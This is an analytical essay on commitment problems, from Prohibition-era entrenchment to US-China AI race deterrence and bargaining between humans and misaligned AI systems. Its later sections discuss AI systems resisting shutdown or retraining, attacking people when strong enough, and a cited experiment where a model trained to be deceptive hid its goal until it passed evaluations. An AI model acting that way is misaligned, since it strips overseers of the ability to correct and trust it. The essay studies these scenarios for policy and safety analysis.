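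Daniel Okrent's history *Last Call* (2010) argues that leaders of the Anti-Saloon League hurried to get the Prohibition amendment through Congress because they expected to lose power after the 1920 census. Cities were growing fast, partly through immigration, and tended to oppose Prohibition. The census would entitle them to more seats in the House.

The census better explains why the League hurried than why it wanted an amendment. The League asked for one in 1913, when the new federal income tax had just made the government less dependent on taxing alcohol. The First World War then helped its cause by turning opinion against German-American brewers and making it seem wasteful to use grain for beer. The amendment was also popular with state legislators, and 46 of the 48 states eventually ratified it. With that much support, the movement might also have succeeded a few years later.

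The 1920 census showed that, for the first time, most Americans lived in towns and cities. The Constitution requires Congress to redistribute House seats after each census, but Congress didn't pass a reapportionment law until 1929, and the new distribution first applied in the 1932 elections. The distribution based on the 1910 census therefore lasted for twenty years.

This delay helped the drys, but it is hard to say how far they caused it. Charles Eagles's history *Democracy Delayed* (1990) found that conflict between rural and urban members was an important reason for the deadlock, and many rural members were dry. But members from the eleven states that would lose seats if the House stayed at 435 also had their own jobs to protect. Members also disagreed about how to calculate each state's share and whether to count immigrants who weren't citizens. Only about a dozen seats would have moved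 between states, too few on their own to threaten the large dry majority, although new district lines within states could have added to the effect.

The Eighteenth Amendment, which established Prohibition, seemed safe until shortly before its repeal in 1933. Senator Morris Sheppard, one of its sponsors, said in 1930 that it was as likely to be repealed as a hummingbird was to fly to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

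The redistribution of seats that the drys had feared did not cause Congress to approve the repeal of Prohibition, because the House that approved it in February 1933 had been elected in 1930, under the old distribution. In December 1932, the same House had fallen six votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Its members had seen the Democrats, who promised repeal, win by a landslide in November, and several more of them now voted for it. Congress then sent the question to specially elected state conventions, bypassing the state legislatures, many of which gave rural areas more than their share of seats. The conventions finished ratifying the repeal in December 1933.

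Public opinion had changed, partly because of how strict the ban was. Some people who supported the amendment had expected it to allow beer and wine, but the law that enforced it banned almost any drink with more than half a percent of alcohol. Smuggling and organized crime made enforcement look hopeless. The Depression then made the jobs and taxes that a legal alcohol industry could provide much more attractive. The drys had protected their policy against a change in the distribution of seats, but they still needed police, juries and ordinary people to cooperate with it. (AI systems that enforced a law without human help could remove that weakness.)

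A more modest settlement might have lasted longer than national Prohibition. The Twenty-first Amendment repealed Prohibition but let each state ban alcohol, and Mississippi did so until 1966. The Anti-Saloon League had given up a similar arrangement when it sought a national ban.

### Early attempts to settle questions about AI

Several American states have already decided that AI systems can't be legal persons. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying or owning property.

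These laws are consistent with the argument about decline, because AI rights are easiest to block while AI systems have no votes and few defenders. But the texts don't show that legislators feared losing a future majority. The enacted laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment, and Utah's covers bodies of water, plants and the weather. Supporters of these laws may have been thinking more about campaigns to give legal rights to rivers and lakes. The laws also do little to bind later legislatures, which could repeal them by an ordinary vote.

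The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is an attempt to prevent a shift in power. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

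Sanders has often warned that AI will take away workers' jobs and concentrate power in the hands of a few wealthy owners. His warnings document a fear that working people will lose power, though people can support the bill for other reasons, such as the danger that nobody could control a superintelligent system. Unlike Prohibition, the bill would keep the present balance of power from changing if it worked, so its supporters would have less need to entrench their own moral views. But the ban would be an ordinary law, and companies or foreign governments that expected to gain from superintelligence would have strong reasons to work for its repeal or ignore it.

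Anthropic's founders have tried to secure control of their company before selling its shares to the public. *Fortune* described the arrangement after the company filed its plans on October 26, 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share, which the seven founders hold through a company, carries 50.1% of the vote. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote.

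Founders who sell or give away shares would normally lose influence over time, so fixing their voting power in advance is consistent with the theory. *Fortune*'s account doesn't establish that these founders acted because they feared losing influence, and founders of other technology companies have kept similar control without claiming a moral mission. The lock-in also has limits. The founders' control ends if the holding company has fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it.

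Investors can read these terms before they buy, and can refuse the shares or pay less for them. In that respect the arrangement is closer to South Africa's constitution than to Prohibition, because the people who give up power to the founders agree to do so. But the founders' votes will also affect how Anthropic's models treat moral questions, and the groups that disagree with the founders on them are not parties to the deal.

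## Would rival states fight over a lead in advanced AI?

German leaders feared Russia in 1914 because nothing would hold a stronger Russia to promises it made while weak. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important area. Delaney imagines that the United States is ahead and China has to decide whether to let it finish building superintelligence, though the roles could be reversed.

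### The case for acting first

Suppose the US promised to respect China's independence whatever happened. If the US then gained a decisive strategic advantage, it could break that promise without the usual penalties, and Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the US could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards. China might gladly accept a share of the wealth from superintelligence, but if it couldn't rely on getting that share, it would have a reason to stop the US project while it still could.

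Poor information adds to the danger. Satellites can show how many data centers a country has, but not how capable the AI systems inside them are. A rival may overestimate the leader's progress, and a leader that has stopped can't easily prove that it has. Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American research closely, but predicting what a new technology will make possible is much harder. Influential people in China also seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might not react in time.

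The US might also keep its promise because breaking it would bring too much harm on itself. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let its holder get its way with almost no harm to itself. If some of China's nuclear weapons could survive an attack, American cities would still be at risk. China would have to rely on that risk continuing to deter the US, and could lose its independence if it stopped doing so.

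### Threats to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree that states will want to stop one another, but they think this could prevent a race. Any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to disable its project before it succeeds. If every government understands this, none has much reason to try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

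These threats, like those that Kocher thinks keep states from starting nuclear programs, work only if a rival notices the dangerous step in time and would rather attack than allow it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to make clear how they would respond and to allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also recommend building large data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

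A researcher at RAND, an American policy research organization, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious moment to attack. The leading country could advance in steps that each seemed too small to fight over, like the small territorial demands in Fearon's model.

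Delaney thinks a threat can work even when it's unclear exactly what would trigger it. Russia doesn't know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility still restrains it. An attacker could also start with minor sabotage and leave time for negotiation.

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the US would then back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that deterrence of this kind slows AI development.

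The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the US does not back down. This could lead to war, though the US might instead continue in better-protected facilities. But on Delaney's numbers, a dangerous confrontation is almost as likely as successful deterrence. The estimates are personal judgments, and the steps are not fully independent, since China would be less willing to attack if it expected the US to escalate.

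### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the US should not race to build superintelligence. They accept the usual premise of those who favor a race, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. But if superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, rivals would have good reason to attack the project. Losing control of an AI system that could defeat a great power would also be disastrous, and a race would leave less time to learn how to control it. Even if the US succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could overpower everyone else in the country, which might end the democracy they had set out to defend.

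Katzke and Futerman think a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the danger, if it could hide its progress, or if the rivals believed they might win. But rivals who don't understand the danger won't be racing, and a project this large would be hard to hide. A race that both sides think they can win would be too close to leave time for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem either, because a state's lead won't last if rivals can steal its work, and they have more reason to attack if they can't.

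Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, because each state would prefer to hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same.

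That conclusion depends on how much winning alone is worth. If it were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, the state would do better to race whatever its rival did. This last case is a prisoner's dilemma, and RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the competition this way. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also uses game theory to study the US and China, and suggests that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. The models can't settle which description is right, because that depends on how likely the winner is to be attacked or to lose control of its own AI.

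A government could understand these risks and race anyway. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the US thinks its own project has a 10% chance of ending in a loss of control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as a loss of control. A government concerned only with national survival would go ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10% would change its decision, provided the US could check that China was complying.

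### Would AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Fearon himself doubts that a lead in AI would make a nuclear-armed rival helpless. He explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy essentially all of its opponent's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defense against them. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible.

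A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to all succeed, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance. The defender could make it harder with decoys, better hiding places and isolated communications. Even very capable AI might therefore be unable to give a leader a reliable estimate of the chance of success. Rapid progress in AI weakens this argument less than it weakens the claim that the technology isn't good enough, because the defender can adapt too if it has time.

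Fearon also doubts that AI-driven economic growth would give a state much military power over a nuclear rival. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He compares war without nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of disaster and the side that cares more may win.

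In terms of Powell's condition, nuclear weapons limit how much a lead in AI can raise the leader's chance of imposing its terms. They also make the loss from conflict, *d*, so large that a shift in power alone may not rule out a deal.

This protects nuclear powers much better than it protects other states, which would depend on allies. Fearon also concedes that AI could temporarily improve the prospects of a first strike, and that efforts to restore the balance could themselves be dangerous. He thinks it is fanciful that AI could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. If he is wrong, a state could impose its values on another without fighting it, and nuclear weapons would do little to prevent this.

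### Why war is unlikely but sabotage may not be

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes that a preventive war over AI is unlikely. In their view, a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, would be more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a rival would be to attack to prevent one.

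A state with a monopoly on AGI would be the declining side, because it is strong for now but expects others to catch up. Its position is like that of the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model of coups, which acts before its temporary advantage disappears. The leading state would also be better placed to win a fight than a state already behind.

In a related article, Burdette and three colleagues examine six ways AI could contribute to a major war, including accidents, bad advice from AI systems and leaders who use foreign aggression to distract from upheaval at home. They think all six are unlikely to start a major war directly. According to RAND's summary, they expect nuclear deterrence, human oversight and leaders' usual preference for managing crises to keep restraining conflict.

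The early nuclear age offers some support for this. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The US attacked neither country. But a war with the Soviet Union would have brought enormous losses even before the Soviets had a bomb, so American restraint is weaker evidence of what a state would do if it expected to lose less by attacking.

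In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller points out that some sabotage of AI projects would cost very little, so even a small chance of success might justify it. The victim might not know whom to blame, which makes threats of retaliation less effective. War could therefore remain unlikely while smaller attacks became common, and any of these could escalate. But Mueller also notes that China may not want to stop American research, because it might do better to let the US pay for the breakthroughs, steal what it can, and use the technology more effectively.

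Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI will do. Even if a disarming first strike is impossible, fear of one could still provoke an attack. Kreps thinks that the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, and that a faster, more transparent race might shorten it. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. Speed would also give nuclear powers less time to make the adjustments Fearon relies on. Mueller wrote in 2025 that he didn't expect AGI before the 2030s, but OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher before then.

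Two sets of exercises suggest how officials might react. In RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to AGI, participants who believed the first country to develop it would gain an advantage favored a more aggressive response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that fell behind regularly entered direct military conflict. Players don't have to live with the results of a war, so these exercises are probably better evidence of how people reason than of how often they would attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI sector more resilient, so that the country can withstand shocks whether or not it wins the race.

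### What statistical studies can tell us

It is hard to test whether expected shifts in power cause war, because most data record the shifts that happened. If a preventive war succeeds, the shift it was meant to prevent never appears in the data. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson addressed this problem in "Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War" (2015) by estimating which shifts states could have expected. They found that war was more likely when the expected shift was larger. However, wars between states are so rare that even a large relative increase can leave the yearly risk low for any one pair of countries.

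Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) is much more alarming. Allison identified 16 cases over about 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. But Allison selected the cases and included no comparison group of rivals whose relative power stayed the same. Many of the wars also had other causes. Three of the four peaceful cases come from the twentieth century, and one of those three is the Cold War, in which both sides had large nuclear arsenals.

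Attacks on nuclear facilities may be a closer parallel to attacks on AI projects. In "Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied when states attacked such facilities, or considered doing so, between 1941 and 2000. They found that this was more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the one developing nuclear technology was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests differed widely. States evidently found a new capability more threatening in some countries' hands than in others'.

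AI could differ from all these cases. A standard index of national power combines total and urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending, so it wouldn't measure a lead in AI software. The atomic bomb may be the closest precedent for such a fast shift in power, but one case is too few to estimate a probability. The studies make it more plausible that expected decline encourages war, but we can't infer from them how a government would respond if it expected to lose most of its power within a year or two.

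### Fear for survival and disagreement over values

Two states with the same moral views could still fight over AI. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, assume that states mainly want to survive, and a state at another's mercy has reason to worry even if the two agree about what is good. Disagreement over values adds to the worry because it gives the weaker state less reason to expect tolerable treatment.

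A simple calculation, not taken from any of these authors, illustrates the difference. Suppose a state expects an outcome worth 40 out of 100 if its rival never gains a decisive advantage. If the rival does gain one, the state expects 30 when the two have similar values and 10 when the rival is hostile to its way of life. Attacking the rival's AI project would have a 50% chance of stopping it, but might lead to a nuclear war that left the state with nothing.

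| State's estimate of the chance that the project will give its rival a decisive advantage | Highest risk of nuclear war worth taking if values are similar | Highest risk worth taking if the rival is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4% |
| 25% | 3% | 10% |
| 50% | 7% | 23% |
| 100% | 14% | 60% |

In this example, a state would accept three to four times as much risk when its rival has hostile values as when its rival is friendlier. The state's belief about what AI can do matters at least as much. A state that sees only a 10% chance of a hostile rival gaining a decisive advantage should accept less risk than one that is certain a friendlier rival will gain it. The figures probably overstate how much risk a state would accept, because they treat nuclear war as only slightly worse than domination by a hostile power.

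Values can also make victory more attractive. In the trust dilemma, states gain little from winning alone because they mainly want security. But a government that wanted its own moral view to prevail everywhere might prefer winning to any shared future, and then no promise of restraint from its rival would persuade it to stop. Some arguments for racing could lead rivals to suspect this motive. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese leaders could reasonably see this as a threat to their survival, even if Amodei cares mainly about democracy.

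Some values make agreement harder even when no state wants to dominate the others. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* observes that nations may care so strongly about sovereignty that cooperation becomes much harder. A government may reject inspections that another would readily accept for the sake of peace, because it sees them as a surrender of independence.

Moral conviction can also favor restraint. When the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, he said he thought it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied the opposite, that defeat by communists would be worse than nuclear war. People who care about everyone who might live in the future have a strong reason to agree with Compton, unless they think the future under their rival would be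 as bad as extinction.

A state's leaders may have more to gain from winning than its people do, and may not share their values. As in Powell's model of a divided country, a governing faction might choose a conflict that is bad for the nation if victory would help the faction stay in power. Superintelligence could increase that temptation by making the faction's control at home nearly impossible to challenge. Citizens who supported a race to protect democracy could then lose it to their own government.

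## Can humans and AI systems with different values make deals that last?

The winner of a race to build advanced AI might still have to negotiate with its own AI systems. If those systems had goals their builders didn't intend, and kept becoming more capable, they would be a rising faction and people would be a declining one.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to this case. He considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can plan around what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as people. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with us. The systems wouldn't need a government of their own to fight. Many copies of one model could act together, or AI systems within a state could rebel, as in a civil war.

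### Why the usual reasons for peace may fail

Fearon's model predicts peace only if the two sides roughly agree about who would win a war and can trust each other to keep the terms of a deal. Goldstein thinks both conditions are unusually likely to fail between humans and AI systems.

Nobody knows how to convert an AI system's test scores into its chance of winning a war. There are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and biological and chemical weapons don't work on computers. AI systems and people may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A deal can fail even if neither side is certain of winning. For example, if a fight would destroy 20% of the value at stake, and people put their chance of winning at 90% while the AI systems put theirs at 50%, that disagreement is enough to prevent a deal. Some leaders might not believe that an AI system could resist at all, so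 they would see no reason to offer it anything.

Even if both sides agreed on today's odds, they would expect those odds to change. Goldstein gives three reasons. Models improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, so companies have reason to keep investing. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. And AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems. Sudden jumps in ability may be especially dangerous, because Fearon's method of keeping the peace through a series of small concessions works only when power shifts gradually.

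Some concessions would themselves shift power, as ceding the Finnish islands would have. For example, an AI system could pursue almost any goal better by improving itself, while people would want a reliable way to switch it off.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians. In his illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3, so a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

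He concludes that the bargaining model gives no strong reason to expect peace. He thinks the risk of war is significant but doesn't estimate it, and we can't infer how likely war is from a list of obstacles to bargaining.

His proposed remedies include measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. Some of his ideas conflict. He suggests making AI systems different from one another so they can't easily act together, but then none could sign an agreement on behalf of the rest. He also suggests letting them take part in democratic politics, which could give them more power as their numbers grew.

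### Trade as a reason not to fight

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company that discovers its system has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, which gives the system a reason to resist. The article represents this conflict with the following payoffs.

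| | AI systems attack | AI systems don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **People don't attack** | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000, when they could have had 3,000.

A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small trades, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack.

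This calculation gives distant trades the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein think discounting later trades would generally just increase the number needed, but it can also mean that no number is enough. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. At a discount rate of 5% a year, trading every day would be worth about 21,000, but trading once a week only about 3,000. The payoffs are invented, so we can't use these figures to work out how much trade would be enough in reality. They do show that the gains from trade have to be large compared with what an attacker could seize.

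For peace to be possible, the two sides must also expect each other to keep trading, but they need much less trust when trade is more valuable. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000, a side should attack unless it is at least 50% sure that the other won't. If trade is worth 21,000, a side needs to be only about 6% sure.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade has this effect among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involved a group that would soon be able to do everything the other could at lower cost.

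### When AI systems no longer need people

People may be able to sell their labor to AI systems for longer than we might expect. Salib and Goldstein imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant $300, because her half hour is worth $500. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better, because people don't need those chips to live. But if it were short of energy, which people do need, it would have reason to take the energy and let them starve.

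Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people have nothing left to offer, or if an AI system can defeat them at almost no cost. Cooperation could break down well before then if both sides foresaw that point. In their game, once fewer than 1,667 trades remain, an AI system would gain more from a surprise attack than from completing them. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein recognize that cooperation depends on there being no fixed last round.

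It also argues that mutually beneficial rights avoid the danger of preventive war, but they do so only while the benefits last. Trade gives both sides more to lose from a fight, but if the AI systems stop needing people, they no longer have much to lose. An example in the style of Powell's model, though not from any of these authors, illustrates the problem. Suppose both sides are very patient, and people would have a 70% chance of winning a fight today, but the AI systems would have a 90% chance later.

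| Share of value destroyed by a fight today | Share destroyed by a fight later | What people can secure by fighting today | What AI systems can insist on later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 35% | 45% | A deal is possible |
| 50% | 5% | 35% | about 86% | No deal can hold |

In the second case, people can expect to keep only about 14% if they wait, so they are better off fighting today, even though fighting destroys half of everything.

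Salib and Goldstein would try to prevent such a shift by attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and could confiscate their property if they disobeyed. People could also build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked. These measures would give AI systems more to lose, but people would have to keep the power to carry them out.

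Even a lasting peace could be bad for people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which for people could be less than they had before AI existed. Suppose people need 20% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and this is also enough for them to keep working. In Mohseni's model, an AI system that doesn't care about people can gain from giving them that share only if it would produce less than 80% as much without their help. If it doesn't need their help at all, it will agree only if they could otherwise make it lose more than 20% of what it can produce. Causing a loss that large becomes harder as the system grows more productive, because the same amount of damage is a smaller share of its output.

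Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful, even about an AI system far stronger than people. If people could move to a rival system's territory, a system that took too much from them would lose their output. A system without rivals might still leave them enough to keep producing, much as a ruler who plans to stay in power limits taxes. Because the system can't steal goods that don't exist yet, people could also refuse to make more than they need to survive unless it paid in advance. But all three arguments assume that the system has a use for what people produce. If it could use their land and energy more productively without them, a threat to stop working would have no effect.

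### Promises to AI systems

For now, people have most of the power, and AI systems would have reason to doubt people's promises. Suppose a company offered a model computing time in exchange for revealing that it had hidden goals. The model couldn't sue if the company broke its word, and it couldn't easily tell whether the offer was real or a test. The company could also use the confession to retrain it.

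Laws could protect AI systems from deletion, but Salib and Goldstein doubt that such laws would be credible. The laws would benefit AI systems but burden people, who would be tempted to repeal them when the burden became heavy. If people expected AI systems to grow stronger, they would have another reason to repeal the laws while they still could. Repealing contract rights would be less tempting, because people would lose their own gains from trade. The article recommends granting contract rights early, while AI systems are too weak to demand them, because a concession that people could easily have refused is better evidence of their intentions.

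Developers have made a few promises of their own. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the trained parameters of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and record their preferences about future models, but not to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard procedure, and Anthropic developed one.

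Anthropic gave up little in making these commitments and asked for nothing in return, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would keep a bargain with an AI system if it had to give up a lot to do so. They could still matter as the start of a record, since later models may learn whether Anthropic kept its word.

### AI systems that can commit to each other

AI systems might be much better than people at making binding commitments to one another. Anthony DiGiovanni models this in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict involving advanced AI. In the model, two AI systems each choose a program for deciding what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. Each program can take account of the other. For example, one system might demand everything if it could prove that the other would give in, and otherwise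 accept no less than half.

The systems can commit in stages instead of adopting a complete program at once. One of them might first hand its later decisions to a successor trained to follow impartial rules, then settle its exact demands after learning more about its opponent. This lets it rule out some bad outcomes early without fixing everything while it knows little.

But a system that waits to commit can end up with less. Suppose two equally strong systems are bargaining over 100 units and a fight would destroy 20, so each can expect 40 from fighting. Without any commitments, they would split the 100 evenly. If one commits first to taking 58, the other does better to accept 42 than to fight. Both therefore have a reason to hurry, and if both commit to 58 before either learns what the other has done, they fight. With these numbers, which aren't DiGiovanni's, a system should commit to 58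 unless it thinks the other is more than 80% likely to do the same.

A system might protect itself by refusing to learn what its opponent has committed to, because the opponent gains little from a commitment the system won't see. But if both did this, they could still make incompatible demands. DiGiovanni suggests that a program could include separate rules for renegotiating, which might prevent a fight when demands clash.

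The model assumes that every commitment is fully believable and leaves out the choices of human developers, so it doesn't show that people could make similar deals with AI systems. People might instead be excluded from these deals. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that better cooperation between AI agents could come at the expense of people who are less able to use the same tools. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), credible commitments could also enable extortion, since a system that can bind itself to keep a promise may also be able to bind itself to carry out a threat. AI systems with different values might therefore find it easier to unite against people than to make reliable agreements with them.

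### Would a well-trained AI system be a rival at all?

An AI system that fully shared its developers' aims would have nothing to fight them about. Developers can also shape their potential rival's values before it becomes powerful, which declining factions usually can't do. If they could train a system to keep its promises even when it no longer had to, that system would be a far safer partner than a human faction whose sincerity they could only guess at.

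They would still need to know whether the training had worked. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude to be deceptive. The model reasoned that it should hide its real goal until it had passed its evaluations. The experiment shows that a system could have a reason to appear more trustworthy than it is, though it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a system.

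Partly shared values may not be enough either. Mohseni finds that an AI system that always wants more resources has to care about people almost perfectly as it becomes more capable, or it will leave them worse off than before AI. A system that wanted only a modest share would be much less dangerous. Mohseni also considers a case where a system has many versions, and those that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. Good values then last only if someone reliably penalizes the versions that lack them, for example by shutting them down or refusing to buy their services.

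A system that shares its developers' aims may still threaten everyone else. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it. For people who disagree with the developers about moral questions, the rising faction would then be human.

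## What would make a promise of restraint believable?

How sure a declining faction needs to be that its rival will keep a promise depends on what it could secure by acting now and on how it values additional resources.

Forethought imagines two great powers competing for 10,000 units of future resources, with the loser ending up with 1. Suppose we add to this example that the declining power could wreck the contest now and keep 100 units. Its rival promises it 5,000 units if it holds back. If the rival breaks the promise, the declining power will have 1 unit.

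Some factions might value each tenfold increase equally, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. On this logarithmic scale, 1 unit is worth 0, 100 units are worth 2 and 5,000 are worth about 3.7. Such a faction should accept the promise if it is at least 54% (2 divided by 3.7) sure that its rival will keep it. A faction that values every unit equally, as total utilitarians usually do, needs to be only about 2% sure.

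| Units promised | Units left if the rival breaks the promise | Trust needed if each tenfold increase matters equally | Trust needed if each unit matters equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 67% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 54% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 37% | 2% |

If a faction values each tenfold increase in resources equally, a better fallback can matter more to it than a better offer. Promising it all 10,000 units would lower the trust it needs from 54% to only 50%, while guaranteeing it 10 units even if the promise were broken would lower it to 37%.

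These figures hold only if wrecking the contest guarantees the declining faction 100 units. If it could instead gamble on a 30% chance of winning all 10,000, a faction that values every unit equally would need to be 60% sure that the promise of 5,000 units would be kept. A faction that values every tenfold increase equally would need to be only 32% sure.

### Penalties and deposits

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest look for ways the United States could reassure adversaries that fear it will gain a decisive strategic advantage. One approach is to accept a cost that makes a promise of restraint more believable. They distinguish four kinds of cost.

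| Kind of cost | When the country pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI models respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that work |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds as a deposit |

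A country that secretly plans to attack will be willing to accept a sunk or installment cost. It gains even more from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained country does, because peace lets it become able to dominate everyone else. Once it can, it bears these costs whether or not it attacks, so they give it no reason to hold back.

Tied hands and reducible costs can make a promise of restraint believable. In Patell and Guest's model, they can keep the peace if the penalty for attacking is at least as large as what an aggressive country would gain. Its rival then doesn't have to find out whether the country is aggressive, because the country wouldn't attack either way.

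But the stakes may outgrow any penalty that a country accepts today. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If AI made an economy grow by 30% a year, a deposit worth 10% of national income would be worth less than 1% of it after ten years. A damaged reputation abroad would also matter less, and voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

A country's leaders or their aims may also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Even a rival that trusts today's leaders to keep their word for moral reasons must consider their successors. Let *c* be what the rival loses by attacking now, and *V* what it loses if the other country later turns on it. If nothing would stop an aggressive leader, the rival holds back only when the chance of a turn toward aggression is at most *c*/*V*. If *c* is 20 and *V* is 80, the limit is 25%, which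 a 3% chance of such a turn each year would exceed within ten years.

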